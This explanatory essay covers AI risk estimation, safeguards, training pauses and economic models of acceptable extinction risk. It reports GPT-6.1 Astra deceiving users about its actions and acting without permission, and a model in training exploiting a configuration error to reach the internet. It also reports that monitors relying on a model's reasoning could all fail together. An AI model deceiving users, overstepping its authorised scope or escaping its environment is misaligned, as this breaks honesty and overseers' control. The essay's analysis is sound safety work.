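After reducing a risk, an organisation has to estimate how much remains, and the estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of twenty. Suppose a developer has three safeguards against dangerous requests, and each fails 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in 0.1 per cent of cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose that a shared cause, such as a faulty software update, disables all three safeguards 2 per cent of the time. Each one still fails 10 per cent of the time overall, so a developer that tests them separately sees nothing unusual. But harm now gets through in about 2 per cent of cases. A fourth safeguard would barely help if the same update could disable it too. Halving how often the shared cause occurs would reduce the figure to about 1.1 per cent.

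The developer can check for a shared cause of failure by testing the safeguards together. In 300 tests of the whole system, it should expect about six failures if the shared cause exists and probably none if it doesn't. The tests must run under the same conditions as real use, because a shared cause may affect only part of a company's operations.

Anthropic found such a case in its own safeguards. The Next Web reports that the company's filters against biological misuse did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers, from May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often without checks that could have stopped even the less capable kind of attacker. A single setting had turned off both the blocking and the logging that would have revealed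 misuse.

Anthropic then had a model search every message people had sent on these platforms. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and a sample of 30 test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk. It also thinks the discovery makes it more likely that the company has similar problems it does not know about.

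The second conclusion matters more for estimating residual risk. When Anthropic published its February risk report, the gap still existed, and the company had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. Suppose a filter stops 99 in 100 dangerous requests but does not run on 1 per cent of traffic. About 2 per cent of dangerous requests then get through, twice the rate measured when testing the filter. Improving the filter to stop 999 in 1,000 would still let 1.1 per cent through, so the developer would do better to find the unfiltered traffic.

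### Challenger and acceptance by habit

An organisation can also come to accept more risk without deciding to. The best-known case is NASA's space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Each joint had two rubber seals, called O-rings, the second as a backup. The night before had been below freezing, and cold stiffens both rings.

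Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, asked people at NASA and its contractors how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle. Their estimates ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and management gave the lowest. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, NASA could expect to lose about one shuttle in 270 years of daily launches.

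The 24 safe flights before Challenger's last were poor evidence for the managers' figure. If the chance of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100 on each flight, NASA still had a 79 per cent chance of completing 24 flights without a loss. It lost two shuttles in the programme's 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called NASA's growing acceptance of O-ring damage the normalisation of deviance. Engineers first found heat damage to an O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. The design did not allow for any damage, but the engineers investigated and concluded that the ring had enough margin, and NASA flew again. As later flights brought worse damage, the same process led people to accept a wider range of it. On one flight the erosion was a third as deep as the cut that had made a ring fail in tests, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected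 that the rings were not supposed to erode at all.

In Vaughan's account, people followed NASA's procedures, took small steps, and documented and signed each decision. She does not think that managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to a schedule. On the evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying at a temperature below that of any previous launch. NASA officials challenged their evidence, in effect asking them to prove that the launch was unsafe, and the company's managers then withdrew the advice.

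### Safety cases

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The burden of proof is on the people who want to go ahead, so the reader assumes that the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. Safety cases spread through the energy, petrochemical and transport industries after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when people began to doubt that following design rules was enough.

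A safety case has four parts, which would look roughly like this for the flaw-finding model:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Objective | The yearly chance of helping an attack that kills 1,000 people is below a stated limit |
| Argument | The safeguards stop enough attackers to keep the chance below that limit |
| Evidence | Results from testing the safeguards together, and checks that they are running |
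| Scope | Which customers, staff and contractors can use the model, and with which safeguards |

In one sketch, Buhl and colleagues treat a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of causing at least 1,000 deaths in one event as unacceptable, which is a thousand times stricter than the imaginary board's limit. They argue that the model in the sketch is too weak to cause such harm. OpenAI could not argue this about the hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra, which has reached the company's Critical level. It would have to argue that its safeguards work or that the model will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe, and Buhl and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to establish this reliably for much more dangerous systems.

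Stating the scope might have helped with the missing filters. To claim that the filters protected all users, Anthropic would have needed evidence from both its main product and the contractors' platforms. But a team that had forgotten the platforms could have left them out of the safety case too. Critics have long said that safety cases give false assurance because they are hard to write and review well. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective.

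OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Under its guidelines, training would stop automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Several senior managers would also review the safety argument and each could veto the run, whereas at NASA the launch went ahead because the engineers with doubts had no veto.

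### Layers of safeguards at OpenAI

The evidence in a safety case has to cover several kinds of safeguard. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, groups them in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* into limits on what a model can do, training that shapes its behaviour, detection and intervention, control over who has access, and measures in the wider world. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025), citing the International AI Safety Report, reports that overlapping layers help but that each has its own limits.

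OpenAI changes which safeguards it relies on most as a model develops. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, use by the company's own staff, and release to outsiders, with a safety review before each new stage. During training, the company is less certain of the model's alignment (whether it acts as people intend), so it relies more on isolation and monitoring. Later, the model needs wider access to be useful, and the company relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. OpenAI says the break-in at Hugging Face in July showed that it should not rely on isolation alone.

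Some of these layers may share a weakness. OpenAI's monitors examine a model's reasoning and actions, and the company measures how well they detect unsafe behaviour from both. If the reasoning did not reveal what the model was doing, every monitor that used the reasoning would become less reliable at the same time.

Reducing a risk can also require more computing and interrupt work. OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. In a pilot review of the system, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses, one of which could have left hundreds of an AI agent's actions unmonitored,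 according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but in October they had not yet verified this.

### Restricted releases

A developer can avoid part of a risk by giving a model only to selected users. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It said the model had found severe flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to companies that could use the model for defence, including Apple, Google and the security firm CrowdStrike, so that they could repair flaws before criminals had a similar model.

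Mint, an Indian business newspaper, calls this approach sensible but points out that Anthropic also gains from it. The company promised to cover the first $100 million of the programme's costs and planned to charge participants for Mythos after that, at five times the price of its predecessor. A reputation for dangerously capable models may also help sales. In 2019 OpenAI declared GPT-2 too dangerous to release, then released it later that year, and no disaster followed. The case for restricting Mythos is stronger, because outside companies, including a direct competitor of Anthropic, joined the effort.

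The value of the head start depends on how quickly people can repair the flaws the model finds. The Next Web reports that Glasswing found 10,000 critical flaws in a month. If software makers could repair 1,500 a month and a careless rival released an equally capable model after four months, 4,000 of those flaws would remain unrepaired. Mint expects rivals to catch up eventually and is most concerned about developers of openly published models, who tend to focus less on safety.

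Restricting access also works only if the restriction holds. In April, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had used models beyond their assigned work. One of those models, Mythos Preview, had been exposed for roughly two weeks without its biological filters. Anthropic closed the gap the same day, and nobody took the model itself or any customer data, according to The Next Web.

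According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), OpenAI was planning a cybersecurity product for a small set of partners that April. For GPT-6 Astra, it planned a general release but limited the model's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers (Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). OpenAI said that more defensive users would get access later. It also had a commercial reason to widen access, since Fortune (2026) reports that the company regards cyberdefence sales as a critical source of revenue.

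This arrangement keeps more of the benefit than withholding the whole model, but it avoids less of the risk. If ordinary users have a model with the same underlying abilities, the developer depends on safeguards to keep them from using those abilities. For those users, the developer has reduced the risk rather than avoided it, and should estimate the remaining risk as it would for any other filter.

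### A withheld model and two pauses

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope or for telling users accurately what it had done. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and stopping it from giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra persisted better than earlier models.

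Astra 6.1 also deceived users about its actions more often than GPT-6 Astra did, and it sometimes pressed on without permission or used outside tools when this might be unsafe, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI hopes to train future models from the same base, so it gave up one release but kept most of its investment. Customers lost little because they still had GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. thezvi thought the world could do without this version.

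OpenAI refused to accept a decline from its previous model, whereas NASA did the opposite with its O-rings. But comparing a model with the previous one sets a weak limit, because the baseline changes with each new model.

OpenAI also stopped training twice. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, after the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards for a model at that level during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. It used the pause to strengthen and test its research environments, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it tried smaller ones. Help Net Security reports that meeting the new security standards caused significant costs and research delays.

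The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The pause did not cover GPT-6.1 Astra. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents test its defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them reach the live internet. After repairs, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. It now trains such models without live internet access.

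A pause is a temporary form of avoidance, and its value depends on what the developer does with the time. These two pauses led to repairs, and the second gave OpenAI evidence about how well its monitoring worked. But both came after a model had got out of its test or training environment. A developer with a written risk limit could pause before an incident, when its risk estimate exceeded the limit or became too uncertain to compare with it.

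Whether a pause moves the risk to another company depends on how competitors respond. thezvi suggested that Anthropic, which then had a clear lead at the high end, should hold back its next large models until the end of the year unless someone caught up. If Anthropic held back, OpenAI's pause would slow both companies. If Anthropic used the time to extend its lead, OpenAI would have more reason to keep its next pause short.

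### What insurance and liability can carry

Insurance works best for losses that are numerous, independent and well documented. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 houses, each worth £200,000 and each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down in a year. It can expect about ten fires, costing £2 million. If it charges £250 a house, it collects £2.5 million, and even 20 fires would cost only £1.5 million more than that.

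Now suppose the insurer covers 10,000 businesses that all use the same AI model. Each still faces the same chance of the same loss, but the loss would come from a single fault that hits them all in one week. The expected loss is still £2 million a year. But the insurer pays nothing in 999 years out of 1,000 and owes £2 billion in the other. A shared cause like the one that defeated three safeguards at once would also bankrupt the insurer. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies.

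Insurers can sometimes reduce a risk while taking it on. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured, and owners had to keep them in good condition to stay covered. An insurer could similarly require an AI developer to prove that its filters are running everywhere. But to charge less for better safeguards, the insurer would need to know how much they reduce losses, and there is no record of AI catastrophes to estimate that from.

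Liability law also transfers a loss from the victims to whoever caused it. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit like this can make a company pay for the harm and encourage others to be more careful, as long as the company can afford the damages.

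A developer's assets and insurance are too small to cover the largest losses. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $500 billion of damage. A safeguard that halved the chance would prevent $250 million of expected harm but save the developer only $10 million in expected liability, because it can lose no more than its assets. A developer that cared only about its own losses would refuse to pay $50 million for the safeguard. If an insurer with $50 billion covered the developer, and both paid out everything they had, victims or taxpayers would still bear $430 billion of the damage.

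In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 partly addresses the problem of paying for large nuclear accidents. Reactor operators must buy private insurance, and after a serious accident they all contribute to a common fund. The insurance and the fund together now provide about $16 billion, and the law limits the industry's liability to that amount. A similar fund for AI developers would pay victims of a moderately large accident faster than a lawsuit could, but at that size it would cover about 3 per cent of a $500 billion loss.

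## Whether irreversible catastrophe can be weighed against benefits

A compensation fund works only if people survive to pay into it and claim from it, and risk appetite also depends on survival. The imaginary bank can lose £1.5 billion in a recession, find out which of its estimates were wrong, and set a better limit the next year. NASA redesigned the booster joints after the Challenger disaster and flew the shuttle again. An existential catastrophe kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, so nobody gets a second attempt.

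An irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction would exceed any society's risk capacity, so a strict rule that appetite must never exceed capacity would forbid accepting any chance of it. Nobody could follow that rule, because asteroids and pandemics already create some chance of extinction, and AI might reduce those dangers as well as add its own. Some economists and philosophers have tried to weigh extinction against benefits like any other loss. Others want a limit on the risk that applies however large the benefits are.

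### How small yearly risks add up

If the chance of a catastrophe is *p* each year, the chance of at least one in *n* years is:

*1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>*

If the risk is 1 per cent a year, humanity has a 74 per cent chance (0.99<sup>30</sup>) of surviving 30 years, so the risk over that period is about 26 per cent.

| Yearly chance | Over 10 years | Over 30 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
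| 2% | 18% | 45% | 87% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 26% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% |

A yearly limit therefore means little unless people know how long the danger will last. The formula also assumes that the yearly chance is known and constant. If people think the chance is equally likely to be zero or 2 per cent, the average is still 1 per cent, but the risk over 30 years is 23 per cent, because in half of the cases there is no danger.

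The danger may also end sooner if people take larger risks at first. A risk of 2 per cent a year for ten years, with almost none afterwards, gives a lower total risk than 1 per cent a year for 30 years. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which richer societies put more of their resources into safety. Faster growth can then raise the yearly risk but lower the total, provided people spend their new wealth on safety.

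### Jones's trade-off between growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should run an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year but might kill everyone. He tries yearly risks of 1 and 2 per cent, which he calls "completely made up". If *g* is the growth rate, δ the yearly risk, *c*<sub>0</sub> today's consumption per person and *u* the utility people get from consumption, society chooses the number of years *T* that maximises:

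*e<sup>−δT</sup> × u(c<sub>0</sub>e<sup>gT</sup>)*

The first part is the chance of surviving for *T* years, and the second is how well off the survivors are. Jones scores extinction as zero.

Society decides whether to continue for another year by comparing the extra consumption with the value of the lives at risk. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times a year's consumption per person. At a risk of 1 per cent, the expected loss from another year is 1% × 6, or 6 per cent of consumption, and the gain is 10 per cent, so society continues. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, and society should stop when it is worth ten years of consumption.

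How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists describe it with a number, γ. At γ = 1, utility is logarithmic, as in the earlier example of the firm with £500 million. At γ = 2, Jones's figures give life at today's level of consumption a utility of 6 and life with infinite consumption a utility of only 7. With a yearly risk of 1 per cent, the best choices are:

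| Curvature (γ) | Years of running the AI | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

At a yearly risk of 2 per cent, the expected loss from another year of using AI is equivalent to 12 per cent of consumption and the gain is 10 per cent, so society should never start, whatever curvature of utility it assumes. With logarithmic utility, doubling the risk from 1 per cent reduces the recommended period of use from 40 years to zero. Estimates of the risk from AI can easily be wrong by more than a factor of two.

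In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble. Society either adopts the AI, with a one-off chance of extinction, or continues to grow at 2 per cent a year. He also considers an AI that halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100. The highest risks worth taking are:

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
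|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

At γ = 2, even infinite wealth justifies a risk of only 7.1 per cent, because it raises utility only from 6 to 7. That gain justifies at most a 1 in 7 chance of losing everything, and ordinary growth would eventually bring much of it anyway, which halves the acceptable chance to 1 in 14. Longer lives raise the limit much more, because the gain and the possible loss are then both measured in years of life, which do not lose value the way extra consumption does.

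Giving future years more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI brings infinite consumption but does not lengthen lives, the added weight lowers the acceptable risk at γ = 2 from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, because the future that could be lost counts for more. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent. This increase arises partly because longer lives mean more people are alive at any time, which the model counts as a gain in itself.

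Jones acknowledges that his models treat the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a one-in-ten chance of extinction. Many people think extinction is worse, which would lower the acceptable risks. Jones also leaves out the option of waiting until the AI is safer. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* to include safety progress during a pause. A 2025 correction to his calculations showed that pausing is best in some cases.

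Experts can try to measure the risk, but the choice of γ is partly a judgement about how much caution a society wants. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, run their own model with γ values from 0.7 to 2. They consider values above 1 typical of most people, but warn that the few who decide whether to deploy the technology may be exceptionally willing to take risks. In Jones's model, when γ is 1 or below, infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction, a result he finds unappealing.

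### What a lower risk is worth

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will develop advanced AI anyway. American government agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per person. Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of a year's output in response to Covid-19, which killed about 0.3 per cent of people.

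How much society should spend also depends on what the money can achieve. In the central case, Jones assumes a 1 per cent chance of extinction at the end of a decade. Safety work could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's output would achieve half of that reduction. On these assumptions, society should spend 15.8 per cent of its output every year for ten years, even if it gives no weight to future generations. If it values one future generation as large as the present one, the figure rises to 29.5 per cent.

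Jones has little evidence about how well safety spending works, so he ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of output, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was very small or the spending achieved too little. In the central case, the spending lowers the risk only from 1 to 0.67 per cent. Under the earlier model with γ = 2, a 0.67 per cent risk would be low enough to go ahead.

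### Bostrom's case for an early launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that even very high risks may be worth taking to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in almost every field. He compares launching it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, since about 170,000 people die every day. He considers only the interests of people alive today and leaves future generations for later work.

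Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

Any risk below about 97 per cent passes this test. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

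People can also launch later, once superintelligence is safer. Bostrom's model treats everyone as having a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, so a year's wait costs each person a 2.5 per cent chance of missing the launch. Waiting pays as long as a year of safety work improves the chance of surviving the launch by a larger proportion than that. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the results are:

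| Risk now | Risk after a year | Improvement in the chance of survival | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 0.5% (from 95% to 95.5%) | None |
| 20% | 18% | 2.5% (from 80% to 82%) | 8 months |
| 50% | 45% | 10% (from 50% to 55%) | 9.4 years |

The 2.5 per cent rate is too high for a short wait. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8 per cent of the population a year, because most people are not yet old. At that rate, the best delay when starting from a 20 per cent risk would be roughly a decade instead of eight months, or somewhat less allowing for the ageing of today's population.

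Someone who cares mainly about whether humanity survives has even less to lose by waiting, because deaths from old age do not endanger the species. If the chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1 per cent a year, the same reasoning favours waiting about 29 years, until the risk from the launch has fallen below 1 per cent. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a forum post on this kind of calculation, found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors should accept a higher risk.

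Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers have a finished system to study, so he favours developing superintelligence quickly and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before deploying it widely. He would accept much longer delays if medicine were about to slow ageing without superintelligence.

### Replies to Bostrom

The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, although Bostrom's earlier work did much to persuade people that they matter. He also thinks Bostrom replaces what people want with a calculation of their well-being. He expects the average person would not accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

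In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic argues that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replies that he doesn't endorse the view that only existing people matter, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible and complex view. Another commenter defends Bostrom's focus on the living by pointing to falling birth rates and to political debates, which are mostly about people alive now.

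A footnote in Bostrom's paper allows *x* to be the share of the population that a launch kills, as well as the chance that it kills everyone. The test would then approve a launch that was certain to kill 97 per cent of people if the other 3 per cent lived for 1,400 years, because the average would rise from 40 years to 42. Most people would call that mass murder. Life expectancy may be a reasonable guide for a patient choosing surgery, but it leaves out too much to justify a launch that could kill other people.

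### The case for a ceiling

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in a 2009 paper on climate change that cost-benefit analysis can break down when extreme outcomes have a "fat tail", meaning that their probability falls slowly as they get worse. Suppose an accident that kills 1,000 people has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, and each tenfold increase in deaths makes an accident five times less likely. Accidents that kill 1,000 people then cause one expected death a year, those that kill 10,000 cause two, and those that kill a billion cause 64. The largest accidents, which nobody has observed, account for about half the expected deaths. If each tenfold increase made an accident 20 times less likely, the smallest accidents would account for about half.

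In Weitzman's model, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so a fat tail can make the expected loss infinite. The model then implies that society should give up almost anything to avoid that loss. The economist William Nordhaus replied that this result holds only under special conditions. Weitzman suggested limiting how bad the worst outcome could be, but the result then depends on the limit chosen. Jones's models avoid the problem because he scores extinction as zero, only 6 points below life today.

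The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a "catastrophic harm precautionary principle" in 2006. He rejects stronger principles that would forbid an activity until somebody proves it safe, because avoiding the activity can be dangerous too. Under the mildest form of his principle, regulators should give improbable catastrophes their full expected value instead of ignoring them. Under a stricter form, they should pay extra to avoid such catastrophes, as people do when they buy insurance. Under the strictest form, when nobody can estimate the probabilities, they should choose the option whose worst outcome is the least bad.

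The strictest form of the principle would rule out superintelligence if that were the only path to extinction. But humanity could also die out without it, perhaps in a pandemic that superintelligence would have prevented. Both options then have the same worst outcome, and the principle doesn't help regulators choose between them. The insurance form still helps because it takes some account of how likely each outcome is.

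In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord bases the case for caution on the value of future generations. Extinction would kill everyone alive and also prevent all the lives that could have followed. If those lives number 10 million billion (10<sup>16</sup>), a figure Bostrom used in earlier work, doubling the value of all eight billion present lives would justify only about a 1 in 1.25 million chance of extinction. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen examines whether people are obliged to act on such calculations, and discusses Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill's argument that they are, because the long-run stakes are so much larger than the near-term ones.

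The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested, by comparison with nuclear safety, that an acceptable chance of extinction from AI would be of the order of 1 in 100 million a year. With eight billion people alive, that is 80 expected deaths a year. HSE's limit for large industrial accidents would be far stricter if regulators extended it to eight billion deaths, although HSE did not design it for such a case. The proposals differ enormously:

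| Basis for the limit | Highest acceptable chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Bostrom, life expectancy of people alive today | 97%, once |
| Jones, faster growth and half the death rate (γ = 2) | 29%, once |
| Jones, faster growth alone (γ = 2) | 4.9%, once |
| Doubling the value of all present lives, with 10<sup>16</sup> future lives at stake | 1 in 1.25 million, once |
| Russell | About 1 in 100 million a year |
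| HSE's limit, extended to eight billion deaths | 1 in 800 billion a year |

Better tests of AI systems would not remove these differences, which come mostly from judgements about whose lives count and how to value them.

No developer could now show that a superintelligence met Russell's limit, so in practice the limit would be a ban until scientists understood such systems much better. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for something similar in October 2025. The institute wants governments to prohibit superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. In the institute's polling, 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

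### Objections to extreme caution

If future generations count as much as people alive today, tiny changes in the probability of catastrophe can determine every decision. Haggstrom quotes Bostrom's 2013 claim that cutting existential risk by "a mere one millionth of one percentage point" is worth at least 100 million lives. Taken literally, this could justify a policy that killed nearly 100 million people to lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million. Nobody can measure a change that small, so almost anyone could claim to have achieved it. Haggstrom has long worried that politicians might take this argument literally, and he has the same worry about Bostrom's new paper.

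In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley agree that this argument demands too much of people alive today and conclude that democratic governments cannot base policy on it. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes. Jones's estimate of how much to spend supports them, because most of his scenarios justify large sums without counting future generations.

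A regulator would do better to ask for evidence of a plausible way the catastrophe could happen than to ignore every probability below some cut-off. With a cut-off of 1 in a million a year, the regulator would ignore risks up to a hundred times higher than Russell's limit allows. Critics doubt that the evidence about AI is strong enough. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that if leading arguments for extinction by AI fail, poverty and global health may deserve more attention than speculative future threats.

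An essay in Breakthrough Journal argues that the debate about AI safety focuses too much on extinction and too little on plausible catastrophes. A 2025 RAND study, for example, ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, although such a war could still kill hundreds of millions. The essay makes a good case for studying smaller disasters more closely. But an AI system that developers could not control might cause disasters of many sizes, so some safeguards would help against all of them.

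Delay also leads to deaths. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to about 31 million more deaths. A launch that killed everyone would kill eight billion people, so the delay would save lives overall if it cut the risk of that outcome by more than about 0.4 percentage points. If it cut the risk by less, as it would if the launch was already very safe, the delay would lead to more deaths than it prevented.

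### When waiting is worth it

Sunstein also proposed that governments should be willing to pay to keep their options open when a harm is irreversible. A society can still launch a superintelligence later if it waits, but it can't undo a launch that goes wrong. Economists call the value of keeping that choice open the option value of waiting.

Suppose a successful launch is worth 100 units to society, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the system is dangerous and would cause a catastrophe that does 1,500 units of harm. The expected value of launching now is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,500, or 20 units. Waiting a year reduces the benefit of a successful launch to 90. During that year, researchers might develop safeguards that halve the risk, or a test that catches four out of five dangerous systems and never rejects a safe one.

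| Choice | Value if a catastrophe costs 1,500 | Value if it costs 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Never launch | 0 | 0 |
| Launch now | 20 | −55 |
| Wait, but learn and improve nothing | 10.5 | −64.5 |
| Wait for safeguards that halve the risk | 50.3 | 12.8 |
| Wait for the test, and launch only if the system passes | 70.5 | 55.5 |
| Wait for the test, but launch whatever the result | 10.5 | −64.5 |

Delaying a launch is better than launching now only if the delay brings safeguards or information, and information from a test helps only if a bad result can stop the launch. People who disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be can still agree to wait for the test. Without the test, those who expect a less severe catastrophe would launch now, and those who expect a more severe one would never launch.

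Real tests may be much less accurate. In one version of Bostrom's model, a system's chance of failing a safety test equals its level of risk, so a system with a 10 per cent risk fails 10 per cent of the time. Several such tests can identify very dangerous systems, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. A developer would learn almost nothing from a pass about whether its system met Russell's limit.

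A pause can also create dangers. Bostrom warns that developers might continue in secret or move their work to the military, and that a temporary ban might become permanent. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) separates the risk of taking the next step in AI development from the risk of the systems a laboratory already has, which continues during a pause. Waiting another month is worthwhile if research in that month removes more future risk than the wait adds. If the remaining development carries a 20 per cent risk and a month of research removes a fiftieth of it, waiting a month removes 0.4 percentage points of risk, which is worthwhile if existing systems add 0.1 points a month. Once the remaining risk has fallen to 5 per cent, another month removes only 0.1 points, so the laboratory gains nothing by waiting longer.

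This calculation assumes that the laboratory will develop AI at the same pace after the pause as it would have without one. If computers improve during the pause, the laboratory could move faster when it resumes and have less time to notice problems at each stage. The pause would then need a limit on how quickly development could proceed afterwards.

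## Who may accept a risk on behalf of others

Economists and philosophers can propose limits on the chance of extinction, but they have no authority to accept that chance for anyone else. Smaller disasters raise the same problem, because the board of the company that made the flaw-finding model can't accept a risk on behalf of hospital patients.

A risk appetite is easiest to defend when the same party bears the risk and gets the reward. A climber on a dangerous rock face may die, but she also gets the climb, knows roughly how dangerous it is, and can turn back. If her route would send loose rocks onto a busy path, her own willingness to take risks no longer justifies the climb. She needs the agreement of the people below, or permission from someone entitled to decide for them. Offering to pay for damage might be enough if the rocks could only dent parked cars, but not if they could kill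 someone.

### What people accept by choice and by imposition

In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to estimate from statistics how much risk the public accepts. He argued that society had reached acceptable balances of benefit and harm by trial, error and correction, so accident records should show where those balances lie. He compared the death rate per hour of exposure with a money value for the benefit, and separated activities people choose, such as hunting and skiing, from those they can hardly avoid, such as living with electric power. He concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. The accepted risk also seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

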